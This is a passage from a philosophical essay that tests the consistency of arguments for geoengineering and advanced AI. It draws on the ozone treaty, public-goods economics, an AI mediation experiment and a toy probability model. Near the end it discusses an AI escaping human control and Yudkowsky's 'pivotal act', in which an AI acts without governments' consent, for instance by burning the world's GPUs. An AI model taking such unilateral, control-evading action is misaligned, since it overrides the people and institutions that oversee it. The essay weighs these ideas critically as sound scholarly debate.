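Paul Crutzen had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, so other scientists listened. He thought that cutting emissions was by far the better course, but that attempts to do so had been "grossly unsuccessful". Hoping to cut them enough to make the sulphur unnecessary looked to him like "a pious wish". He therefore asked for research, beginning with computer models, and insisted that nobody use the prospect of cooling to justify inadequate climate policies. So far his pessimism has been justified. SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026), a collection of experts' reflections on his essay, reports that carbon dioxide emissions reached a record in 2025, more than 25 per cent above their level when he wrote it.

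### Preparing the lesser evil

In *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, Gardiner (2010) reconstructs Crutzen's reasoning as the "Arm the Future" argument. In this argument, cutting emissions is the best policy, but there has been little progress and little reason to expect more. If that continues, people some decades from now may have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, which is also bad but less so. They will be able to choose geoengineering only if somebody has done the research, so the research should start now.

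Some enthusiasts make the bolder claim that cooling is cheap and "administratively simple" because one country could do it alone. The economist Scott Barrett has called the economics "incredible". Stephen Gardiner calls the claim of simplicity morally and politically naive. He doubts that major countries would stand aside while one government or company changed their climate. The effects would differ between regions, so countries would disagree about how much cooling to have and who should pay for the damage. He thinks they would need an international agreement to avoid serious conflict, but the lack of international agreement was the reason for considering geoengineering.

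But Gardiner's objection shows that cooling without agreement would be dangerous, not that it would be impossible. Morrow and Svoboda (2016), in *Geoengineering and Non-Ideal Theory*, judge that a powerful state or a small coalition could probably go ahead without everyone's consent. A group of small island states probably couldn't if the great powers objected.

Gardiner also applies the same pessimism to the call for research. If emission cuts, adaptation, compensation and political reform all have no realistic chance, he asks, why would a modest research programme do better? This charge of inconsistency is easy to answer for research, because research is cheap. Clark (2023), in *How to Argue about Solar Geoengineering*, puts worldwide funding between 2008 and 2021 at just over $100 million, and a government that refuses to rebuild its energy system may still pay for a laboratory. Gardiner's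 question is much harder to answer for the later stage, when governments would have to use the results sensibly for decades.

He also objects that research might weaken the effort to cut emissions, and so help cause the emergency it was meant for. He adds that there are other ways to prepare, such as a crash programme to make clean energy very cheap, a stockpile of solar panels or a programme for climate refugees. Finally, he sees a moral difference between preparing for an emergency and preparing for one that your own wrongdoing will cause.

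Freiman's criticism of Rawls has the same structure as the charge against AI's defenders, but on geoengineering he takes the other side. *Picking Our Poison* (Freiman 2022) argues that if people really are forced to choose between catastrophe and less harmful geoengineering, they ought to geoengineer. Freiman adds that someone who campaigns for better policies, expects to lose and works on a backup has done nothing wrong. That seems right about the researcher, but it doesn't excuse the governments whose inaction made the backup necessary.

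### Would selfish states help the poor?

Joshua Horton and David Keith added a moral argument to Crutzen's case in a 2016 essay. They argued that countries will probably not cut emissions enough, that the poor will suffer most as a result, and that well-researched geoengineering could reduce that suffering in the short term. Horton explains in *One Good Reason Why the Left Should Give Geoengineering a Second Look* that the poor have the most to gain because many of them live in the tropics and depend directly on local crops, which heat easily damages.

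Marion Hourdequin replied that countries like the United States could already help the poor if they cared to, by paying for flood defences abroad or taking on a larger share of the world's emission cuts. Horton and Keith seem to assume that they will do neither. She asked why the same countries would put the poor first when they developed a way to cool the planet.

Clark points out that Horton and Keith's essay already contained an answer. They had claimed that if the scheme was well designed, countries pursuing their own interests might help the rest of the world "as a virtual byproduct", not that rich countries would put the poor first.

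This answer passes the consistency test. Suppose a rich country helps poor ones only when it also helps itself. It won't pay for flood defences in Bangladesh, because it would get little in return. It won't cut its emissions fast enough, because it would bear the cost now while most of the benefit went to other people. But it may well pay to cool its own climate, and because the particles spread around the globe, it would cool other countries too. Horton and Keith make all three predictions from one assumption about motives, and the predictions differ because the country's own gain differs in each case.

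Passing the test makes the argument coherent, but it holds only if cooling that suits the rich also suits the poor. Clark thinks this condition is easy to meet, given how bad unchecked warming would be, but cites research suggesting that cooling could increase the risk of malaria in some developing countries. Svoboda (2019), in *The potential for climate engineering with stratospheric sulfate aerosol*, finds a strong case for further research but warns that the models are uncertain and that the technique could create new injustices.

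The answer also doesn't meet Hourdequin's wider objection, in *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the ‘Global Poor’* (2018), that Horton and Keith consider who would benefit but neglect who gets to decide. Morrow and Svoboda explain that cooling by a few powerful states is feasible largely because most of the world has no say in it. If everyone had a say, they would have to agree on when to start, how much to cool and when to stop, which could be about as hard as agreeing on emissions. So Horton and Keith can keep their assumptions consistent only by defending a less just kind of geoengineering.

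### Clark's two tests

Britta Clark applies both the accuracy test and the consistency test to each side of this debate, and finds that both sides often fail.

Some supporters of research fail the accuracy test. Keith argued in the *New York Times* that research would be worthwhile even if the world eliminated its emissions by 2050, because heatwaves and severe storms would continue at 1.5 or 2°C of warming. This argument assumes full compliance from now on. Clark sees some use in such arguments for describing a goal and showing who is to blame for missing it. But they can't settle what to do now. When Clark wrote, existing policies were expected to lead to 2.7°C of warming by the end of the century, and a technology that conscientious governments could use safely may not be safe with the governments we have.

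Clark rejects Hourdequin's charge that Horton and Keith are inconsistent, but then makes a better one. If rich countries are as selfish as Horton and Keith assume, cheap geoengineering gives them less reason to cut emissions. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, liked geoengineering because he expected it to deal with warming "for just a few billion dollars a year". Horton and Keith are pessimistic about emission cuts when they explain why geoengineering is needed, but they seem to assume that the cuts will continue once it is available.

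A slower transition would also make cooling harder to stop. Crutzen found it reassuring that people could end the injections at short notice and the atmosphere would return to its earlier state within a few years. But if carbon dioxide had kept building up, stopping suddenly would bring on the warming the injections had masked rapidly, an effect researchers call termination shock.

Even an unselfish planner might cut emissions more slowly. Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, points out that the economic models used to find the cheapest or best climate policy produce slower emission cuts once modellers add solar geoengineering. Clark estimates that in one such model humanity emits about 600 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide before the amount in the atmosphere peaks, roughly fifteen years of today's emissions. Clark objects that later generations would have to keep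 up the cooling while they removed the extra carbon dioxide. So a government could delay by following its economists' advice, and better motives alone wouldn't solve the problem.

None of this proves that geoengineering would slow emission cuts. Clark's rule requires anyone with special optimism or pessimism about a technology to justify it. A critic can say that voters will care less about climate change once the damage is less visible. A supporter can reply that cooling would save money on adaptation, which governments could spend on clean energy. The supporter can also cite some research in which people who learned about geoengineering became more committed to cutting emissions. Freiman adds that countries might cut their emissions faster to keep a desperate neighbour from cooling the planet alone. Clark considers the question open.

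The right plan also depends on what kind of misconduct to expect, not just on how many people won't cooperate. In Clark's example, ten people are building a dam before a flood, and five of them refuse to help. If those five sit drinking coffee, the others can and should finish the dam with extra work. If the five steal materials and break down finished sections, the others may do better to give up on the dam and prepare for the flood individually.

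Clark expects people with political power to keep pursuing their interests as they see them. Clark prefers this to the more common assumption that nations serve the interests of their current citizens, because leaders are often corrupt and it isn't clear that a state has one unified interest. Politicians, companies and interest groups with a large influence on policy are a better guide to what a state will do. This forecast is more realistic but hard to test, because Clark allows that the powerful can misjudge their interests and change their minds, so almost anything they did would fit it afterwards. It becomes useful when someone specifies which actors matter and what they stand to gain.

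Under that assumption, Clark compares two bad futures. If scientists give up the research, fossil fuel interests still slow the transition, temperatures pass 1.5°C, and nobody has a quick way to relieve the harm. If the research goes ahead, emission cuts are slower still, rich countries set the global temperature to suit their own economies, and the risks of conflict and termination shock increase, but later governments may be able to prevent some of the damage. Clark doesn't choose between them, and notes that rules for governing geoengineering could change both. Unlike much of the earlier debate, the comparison is fair, because it assumes the same flawed people are in charge in both futures.

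### When the powerful predict their own misconduct

Clark warns that this method is for people who are willing to do their part and need to plan around others who aren't. A fossil fuel executive can't use it to plan around the bad behaviour of fossil fuel executives, because her own choices help make the forecast true.

Morrow and Svoboda make a similar point about political feasibility. They argue that an advocate may settle for a worse policy only if the better one would be unlikely to succeed even after the advocate had made every effort morality requires. Resistance to a good policy doesn't give anyone "carte blanche" to adopt an unjust one, especially when the resistance comes from the wrongdoers' own weakness of will.

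Sand, Hofbauer and Alleblas (2023) argue in *Techno-fixing non-compliance* that countries that turn to geoengineering because they didn't cut emissions remain responsible for that failure, and may owe compensation for it. They compare these countries to Professor Procrastinate, a well-known philosophical example, who has promised to review a paper but knows he is too lazy to finish it. When the paper arrives, he should turn it down, since accepting would only waste the editor's time. He is still to blame for breaking his promise, because laziness, unlike a traffic jam, doesn't make him unable to keep it.

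So whether a forecast is a good reason depends partly on who gives it. An island state can plan around American emissions as a fact, but the American government can't use them as its excuse. Likewise, an AI company may plan around what its rivals will do, but it can't count its own refusal to slow down among the facts that make slowing down impossible. The forecast may still be accurate. Clark's warning is about what the powerful can justify to others, and an outsider deciding what to expect from them should still use the most accurate forecast available.

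### The same mistake in reverse

In 2022 more than 60 scientists and other academics signed a letter calling for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. They wrote that "the current world order seems unfit" to agree on fair and effective control of it, and that decarbonising the world's economies "is feasible if the right steps are taken". Clark asks why a world order that can't agree on how to control geoengineering should be able to replace its energy system fast enough. And if governments could manage that, why couldn't they use cooling responsibly to reduce the harm that is already unavoidable?

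The signatories could reply that "feasible" doesn't mean "likely". Clark allows for critics who expect governments to disappoint either way, and who think that slow emission cuts are bad but even slower cuts combined with geoengineering would be worse. That position is consistent, but critics who hold it are no longer contrasting a dangerous technology with a good political solution, and they have to show that the second bad outcome is worse than the first.

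Their proposed ban raises the same difficulty, since governments would have to agree to it under the current world order too, but here they have a better answer. The ban is a single rule that asks governments to keep abstaining from something hardly anyone was proposing to deploy soon. Joint control would require governments to keep agreeing on how much to cool the planet and whom to compensate. It is consistent to expect the easier agreement and doubt the harder one.

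Clark doesn't discuss AI, but the same charge applies to it. A critic might believe that the major powers can agree to halt advanced AI and will keep their word, yet dismiss the benefits of AI because governments would hoard new vaccines, delay new power plants with permits and use new sensors to watch their own citizens. This reverses the necessity argument, because the critic trusts states to stop AI but not to use its products well. If a halt needs cooperation *h*, good use needs *u*, and people will provide *c*, the critic is assuming that *h* ≤ *c* < *u*, which is coherent only if halting AI takes less cooperation than using its products well.

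A halt might be easier to achieve than distributing a new technology, because it could depend mainly on a small number of companies and the governments that can regulate them, while distribution involves far more people. Grace's point that obstruction is the easier task also favours the halt. But a halt requires rivals to give up something they value and to trust each other, while a country that vaccinates its own people benefits whatever its rivals do. The critic, like the defender, therefore has to make the comparison for each product.

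A critic might also argue that AI makes governments behave worse, for example by giving the people who control it so much power that they no longer need public support. That argument offers the kind of justification Clark asks for, because it explains why the technology would change how people act. It needs evidence, as does the optimist's hope that AI will make governments wiser.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

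Crutzen could recommend research and let later generations decide whether to use the technology. Research has its own dangers because, as Gardiner warns, people tend to finish big projects once they have started them. But a computer model of sulphur particles can't harm the climate. Building advanced AI is itself dangerous, because the system might escape human control before it has designed any vaccines. A defender of AI therefore can't use the modest conclusion of the "Arm the Future" argument, that we should develop the option now and decide later whether to take the risk.

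In another respect AI has the advantage, because many of the products people hope it will produce would remove the cause of warming, while solar geoengineering hides warming and leaves the cause in place. A country that replaces its coal plants with cheaper clean power has cut its emissions, so Clark's worry that states will use the technology instead of cutting emissions mostly disappears. The country also wouldn't face anything like termination shock if someone later switched the AI off, because the new power plants would still work.

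The same worry arises when the technology is still only a hope. Schmidt was prepared to give up climate targets for solutions that AI had not yet found. Clark notes an important moral difference between slowing the energy transition when a technology is ready to limit the harm and slowing it because such a technology may one day work. Geoengineering wasn't ready when Clark wrote, and Schmidt's solutions weren't either.

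Horton and Keith's answer is the hardest part of the debate to apply to AI. It works because a selfish country can't keep the cooling to itself. But a country can easily supply a vaccine only to its own citizens, and a sensor that detects hidden weapons does little good until the country that might be hiding them lets inspectors in.

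## The reply that some remedies need less cooperation

The best answer to the charge of inconsistency is that some inventions require less cooperation from governments than treaties do, so the technical route's threshold *t* is lower than the political alternative's threshold *p*. Economists know a fair amount about when this happens. Their analysis starts with how the efforts of separate people or countries combine.

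### One effort, every effort or the total

A public good, such as national defence, benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everybody contributed. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. In a *weakest-link problem*, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. In a *best-shot problem*, only the largest contribution counts, as when several people pursue the same discovery and one success is enough for all of them.

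The economist Scott Barrett has applied these categories to countries, and Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* illustrates them with three dangers. Deflecting an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years is a best-shot problem. One country would pay the full cost to ensure its own survival, so the only possible failure would be in the engineering. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate contacts, the disease would still exist. Climate change depends on all countries' combined emissions.

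Smallpox killed over a million people a year when the campaign began, almost all of them in poor countries. Rich countries gained from eradication too, because they could stop giving their own people a costly and somewhat dangerous vaccine. So every country had a reason to do its part as long as the others did theirs. But a country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts even if it makes none itself, as with Freiman's levee. A climate treaty therefore has to attract wide participation, give its members a reason to comply, and require very deep cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did none of these. The United States stayed out, China joined without having to reduce anything, and Canada exceeded its limit by more than 30 per cent without facing a penalty.

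Countries can still fail to solve weakest-link problems that they want to solve. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and *Resources* doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox today, when polio survives in places such as the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. The obstacle there is a lack of ability more than a lack of willingness. This matters for the necessity argument because pessimism about politics can be about either one. Someone who thinks governments are selfish can still expect them to join an eradication campaign, unless they also think many governments are incapable of it.

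The asteroid example makes best-shot problems look easier than they usually are. Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with ordinary public goods problems, people tend to underprovide less in weakest-link problems and more in best-shot problems. Experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed this. Anyone who slacks off in a weakest-link problem gets less, which Hirshleifer thought helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. In a best-shot problem, everyone would rather somebody else paid. Suppose a remedy costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of a hundred countries. No country will buy it alone, even though it is worth 300 in total. The asteroid is an exception because survival is worth more to one country than the entire cost of the remedy.

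So a country that could supply a remedy alone must also gain enough from it to do so. For solar geoengineering, *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering* (Barrett, 2008) states that if the country that would benefit most gains more than the whole project costs, we can be fairly sure that somebody will try it. If no country gains that much, a group whose combined gains exceed the cost could still do it together. But then doing nothing is also a stable outcome, since no country has a reason to start alone.

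By Barrett's own figures, whether the United States would pay for cooling alone depends on the cost. He cites an estimate that climate change would cost the country the equivalent of about $2.5 billion a year. Estimates of the cost of cooling ranged from $1 billion to $8 billion a year. The United States would act alone at $1 billion but would need partners at $8 billion. Crutzen's estimate was much higher, and at that cost cooling would require a large coalition or a country that expected far more damage. Barrett thinks a coalition would last once it had formed, because the risk of termination shock would give members at least as much reason to continue as they had to join.

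Whether a danger is a best-shot problem therefore depends on the remedy. Limiting warming by cutting emissions takes the combined efforts of many countries, but limiting it by reflecting sunlight may take only a few. So Horton and Keith did not contradict themselves when they expected selfish states to fail at cutting emissions but succeed at reflecting sunlight.

The drawback, as in Hourdequin's objection, is that a few countries can then decide for everyone. Barrett considers this the main challenge of geoengineering and compares it to the decision about the last stocks of smallpox virus, which two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, kept after eradication. When the World Health Organization asked its members in 1998 what to do with the stocks, Russia wanted to keep its samples, the United States and three European countries were undecided, and the 74 other countries that replied all favoured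 destruction. The United States then decided that it needed its stock too. The members agreed to delay destruction for research and later extended the delay, and both laboratories still had the virus when Barrett wrote. Barrett considers this a fortunate outcome because every country had a part in the decision, although the two countries holding the virus also got what they wanted.

The categories apply separately to inventing and adopting the products people hope AI will deliver. Invention is nearly always a best-shot problem, because once one laboratory has a working design, nobody else has to invent it. Adoption can be any of the three. A better battery needs only one inventor, but it reduces emissions in proportion to how many people buy it. Even if an AI had designed a perfect smallpox vaccine, eradication would still have required Somalia's cooperation. Optimists who compare AI to an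 asteroid mission are often right about invention, but they assume without argument that adoption works the same way.

### Making cooperation cheaper

Technology can also help a treaty succeed by reducing what its members have to do. Satellites did this for arms control by letting each side count the other's missiles from space. The best-known environmental example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. People disagree about whether the technology or the treaty came first, which also makes the protocol a good test of how the two are related.

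Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, did most of the damage to the ozone layer, which protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts how two chemists, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, warned in 1974 that these gases could harm the layer. Americans, who accounted for nearly half of world use, soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 their government banned CFCs in most of them. This cost little. But European governments thought the science too speculative, and Britain in particular earned a lot of foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, so negotiations made no progress for years.

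In the mid-1980s, scientists reported a huge hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and American industry, which had fought regulation, began to support international limits. Sunstein says that the companies' reasons remain unclear, but that they had apparently made significant progress on safe substitutes by 1986. They could hope to sell these substitutes, and after years of restrictions at home they had less to lose from a treaty than their European competitors. European officials suspected the American companies of developing substitutes in secret.

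Sunstein's main explanation for the treaty's success is American self-interest. Two government bodies estimated that ozone loss would cause more than five million additional deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The benefits of acting were so large, and the expected costs so low, that the United States would have gained from making the required cuts even if nobody else had. Prominent analyses of the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, found that the United States would lose even if everyone complied. On this account, Montreal succeeded because it required very little sacrifice, partly because of progress on substitutes.

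Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the claim that the substitutes were already available. Dugoua counted the US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Few appeared before 1987, and many more afterwards. To rule out a general boom in chemistry as the cause, Dugoua compared these molecules with other industrial chemicals unconnected to ozone. On this comparison, the treaty increased patents by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent. A second method, which weighted the other chemicals to match the substitutes' record before the treaty, gave increases of about 135 and 180 per cent.

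Dugoua found that the monthly number of patents on substitutes climbed gradually after governments signed. If companies had been hiding finished substitutes, they would have had strong reason to patent them immediately, before a competitor did. Of the firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before, although the more experienced firms filed most of the patents. Public alarm doesn't seem to explain the increase either, since patents also rose sharply for molecules used only in industry, where consumers never saw them.

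This is good evidence that most of the work came after the treaty, but weaker evidence about what companies believed beforehand, because a manager can expect a substitute to succeed long before there is anything to patent. DuPont and Allied, the two firms with the most patents, probably had a head start, since within weeks of the signing they applied for some patents that later inventors cited heavily. Dugoua's figures also combine the effects of the original treaty with those of its later amendments and the national laws that implemented it.

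Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "available". Chemists had known about molecules of this kind since the 1930s. Some companies began research on them in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. The 1987 treaty required only a 50 per cent cut by 1998, which industry thought it could manage, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. These terms made research worthwhile. The research made larger cuts look affordable, and governments agreed to a complete ban in amendments in 1990 and 1992.

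So cheaper technology did make a stricter treaty possible, as an optimist about AI would hope. But a lack of ideas wasn't why the companies stopped working on substitutes in 1981. If an AI had given DuPont a list of the most promising molecules that year, DuPont would probably have filed it away, because nobody was going to make its customers pay more. An AI that found a way to make substitutes cheaper than CFCs would have been far more useful, since customers would have switched without a treaty. Falling prices have given solar power some of this advantage. A remedy that is more expensive than what it replaces still needs a government to require it or pay for it.

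The history also counts against the premise that politics will fail. Barrett argued in earlier theoretical work that large environmental agreements form only when countries would have done nearly as much without them. Dugoua replies that this argument treats the cost of cutting pollution as fixed. If each modest, binding agreement makes the next cut cheaper, governments can eventually agree to things they would have refused at the start. Anyone who forecasts that politics will fail because action is expensive therefore has to account for how even a weak treaty could lower the expense. The inventors in this case were ordinary chemists responding to a law, so the example supports the hope for better technology but gives no reason to run the risks of advanced AI.

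### Helping people to agree

AI might also make people more willing to cooperate, by helping them find something they can all accept. The best-known experiments on this come largely from Google DeepMind, the company that Hassabis runs. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that reasonable people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

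The machine works like a mediator who meets each side in private. In a typical session, five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a simulated election picks a winner. The participants then rank several of the machine's statements themselves and write criticisms of the one they like best. The machine uses those criticisms to write a new set, and the group votes again.

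To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The advantage is real but not large, and the mediators were amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, but adjusting for length did not eliminate participants' stronger endorsement of them.

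The effect on people's opinions is more relevant here. Agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't converge. The machine's revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight, so it didn't simply side with the majority. But opinions also seemed to converge in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so mediation itself may matter more than having a machine do it. And in about 60 per cent of rounds, participants said their view hadn't changed.

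The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

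On climate, support for reaching net zero emissions rose from 75 to 80 per cent. Three-quarters of the group already agreed before the machine mediated, so disagreement about the goal can't be what holds up emission cuts. A mediator might help more with the question of who should pay, but people would then have something to lose, whereas agreeing with a statement in the experiment committed nobody to anything. Diplomats negotiating a treaty have instructions from governments, may gain by hiding what they would accept, and need to know whether the other side will keep its word. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants have to be willing to contribute in good faith, and that their machine can't check facts.

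A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, notes that relatively little empirical work has tested how well language models support deliberation, despite much speculation and many demonstrations. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. That concern is especially important for treaties, because negotiators may have to rely on each other for years after they agree on a text. The machine's underlying model is now very old, and current models would probably write better statements. Better statements still wouldn't give a government a reason to keep a promise that had become burdensome, so the experiment's result is encouraging for discussion but only slight evidence about cooperation between states.

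### An example with invented numbers

A small model with invented figures shows how much these differences matter. Suppose that governments and the public will cooperate against a danger to some degree, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that every value is equally likely. A treaty would work if cooperation is at least 80, so it has a 20 per cent chance of working.

Suppose that AI has a 70 per cent chance of inventing a remedy, and that the remedy needs a cooperation level of at least 60 to work. There is a 40 per cent chance of that much cooperation, so the chance that the remedy is invented and works is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 per cent. An enthusiast who considers only the invention would put the chance of success at 70 per cent.

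Even 28 per cent is too high for someone making the necessity argument, because that argument assumes the treaty will fail. In the model, the treaty fails when cooperation is below 80, so the remedy can be adopted only if cooperation lies between 60 and 80, a quarter of the remaining range. Its chance of adoption falls from 40 to 25 per cent, and its overall chance falls to 17.5 per cent. In general, if AI invents the remedy with probability *q*, the remedy's chance after the treaty has failed is *q*(*p* − *t*)/*p*, as long as *t* is below *p*.

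If the remedy needs a cooperation level of only 30, adoption has a 62.5 per cent chance even after the treaty has failed, and the overall chance is about 44 per cent. Someone thoroughly pessimistic about treaties can therefore make a respectable case for the technical route. But if the remedy needs as much cooperation as the treaty, even a brilliant invention has no chance once the treaty has failed.

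| Cooperation the remedy needs | Chance that the remedy works | Chance if the treaty fails | Chance that the treaty or the remedy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 49% | about 44% | 55% |
| 60 | 28% | 17.5% | 34% |
| 80 | 14% | 0% | 20% |

AI could instead invent something that makes the treaty easier, as cheaper substitutes did for the ozone agreements. If this lowers the treaty's threshold from 80 to 60, the treaty's chance of success doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. Allowing for the 30 per cent chance that AI invents nothing useful, the overall chance is 34 per cent, the same as when the treaty and a separate remedy with a threshold of 60 are both available. So in this model, the reason to prefer one invention to another is how far it lowers the amount of cooperation that success requires, not whether it bypasses politics or helps it.

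The model also shows why more pessimism about politics doesn't necessarily make AI more attractive. If cooperation can only be between 0 and 50, neither the treaty nor the remedy that needs 60 can be adopted. Only the remedy with the low threshold of 30 is still possible. Its chance of adoption is 40 per cent, and its overall chance falls from 49 per cent to 28 per cent.

### What the model leaves out

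The model still puts all cooperation on one scale, which is probably its least realistic feature. If diplomats' decisions about a treaty were unrelated to households' decisions about heat pumps, the treaty's failure would be no evidence about adoption, and the remedy that needs 60 would keep its 28 per cent chance. If both sets of decisions depended on exactly the same attitudes, its chance would be 17.5 per cent. Most real cases should fall in between, so a difference in the *kind* of cooperation helps the defender even if the amounts are similar.

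The model's sharp thresholds suit problems where one failure ruins the whole effort better than problems where each contribution helps. Smallpox isn't eradicated if it persists in one country, but half the planned emission cuts still prevent a good part of the harm. The model counts partial success as failure, so it undervalues a half-successful climate treaty, but it also undervalues a clean technology that only half the world buys.

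It also treats the chance of invention as fixed, although the ozone treaty shows that political decisions can lead to inventions. And it assumes that people work just as hard on the treaty while they wait for AI. If the hope of a remedy led governments to abandon the treaty, the chance of success with a remedy that needs 60 would be 28 per cent instead of 34, only eight points better than with the treaty alone. Schmidt's proposal to give up on climate targets and bet on AI is such a choice.

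The largest omission is the danger from AI itself. In the example with a threshold of 60, AI raises the chance of dealing with the original danger from 20 to 34 per cent, a gain of 14 points. If an AI catastrophe would be as bad as that danger, and the two harms add up, developing AI is worthwhile only if its risk of causing a catastrophe is below 14 per cent. If the catastrophe would be ten times as bad, the limit is 1.4 per cent. With a threshold of 30, the gain is 35 points, so the limits rise to 35 and 3.5 per cent.

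These limits apply only if nobody would find the remedy without advanced AI. If ordinary research, or a narrow system built for the task, had half as good a chance of finding it as advanced AI, then advanced AI would add only 7 percentage points in the example with a threshold of 60. The acceptable risk would then be 7 per cent for a catastrophe as bad as the original danger, and 0.7 per cent for one ten times worse.

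## Remedies that would need nobody's agreement

If the remedy in the hypothetical example needed no cooperation, it would have a 70 per cent chance of working after the treaty had failed, the same as the chance that AI invents it. Someone who expects AI to supply such a remedy can consistently be as pessimistic about politics as they like. But the AI would have to be powerful enough to act on the world without waiting for governments to license, buy or obey anything.

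### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

The best-known idea of this kind is Yudkowsky's *pivotal act*, which addresses the danger from AI itself. He fears that even if one developer builds a safe AGI, another will soon build an unsafe one that kills everyone. A pivotal act is a step the first developer could take to prevent that. Yudkowsky's usual example is to have the AI burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI systems.

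Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that developers who want to carry on are about as capable as the people who want to stop them, so stopping them takes an AI that can do things no human could work out. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes the essay in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Yudkowsky dismisses gentler plans, such as having a language model post well-argued science on Twitter, because they wouldn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He also thinks that "there are no pivotal weak acts," meaning that any AI strong enough to prevent all rival projects is too strong for its limits alone to make it safe.

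Yudkowsky's plan passes the consistency test, because he expects little of governments and the plan doesn't depend on them. He isn't hopeful about superintelligence either, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book against it called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But a pivotal act against rival AI projects can't be a reason to start building AI, because without such projects nobody would need it. The case for it depends on the claim that nobody can stop AI. To support the hope that AI will cure the world's problems, somebody would have to use the same sort of power against pandemics, climate change or war.

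### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a reason to want that power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom thinks cities would not have survived if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

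Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and the world can't reliably stop states from harming each other. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

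If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, general protection requires extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious activity and alerts human officers. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Every country would have to take part, because a single malicious person in a country that refused could start a pandemic that killed billions.

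Creating this protection by agreement would take far more cooperation than an ordinary treaty, and Bostrom is not optimistic. He points out that decades of fear of nuclear war produced only limited disarmament, and that a new danger might leave no time to negotiate. But he notes that, under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could also impose the protection on everyone else in a dire emergency, even by means that were not fully legitimate.

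Bostrom does not recommend this. He says that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the protection would be worth those dangers. His argument gives one reason in favour of such power, and the strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

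### Consent or imposition

A defender who turns to remedies this powerful faces a dilemma. If governments and the public must agree to the remedy and adopt it, the defender still has to answer the charge of inconsistency. If they don't, somebody imposes it on people who never agreed, and the objection becomes that nobody has the right to do this. Hourdequin made much the same objection to geoengineering.

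The dilemma has exceptions, because people sometimes welcome help they didn't have to approve. Bostrom mentions the ability to deflect meteors. Hardly anyone would object if one country pushed an asteroid off a collision course, because everyone would gain and the country would not end up in charge of anyone. Even this requires some trust, since a rocket that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one towards it.

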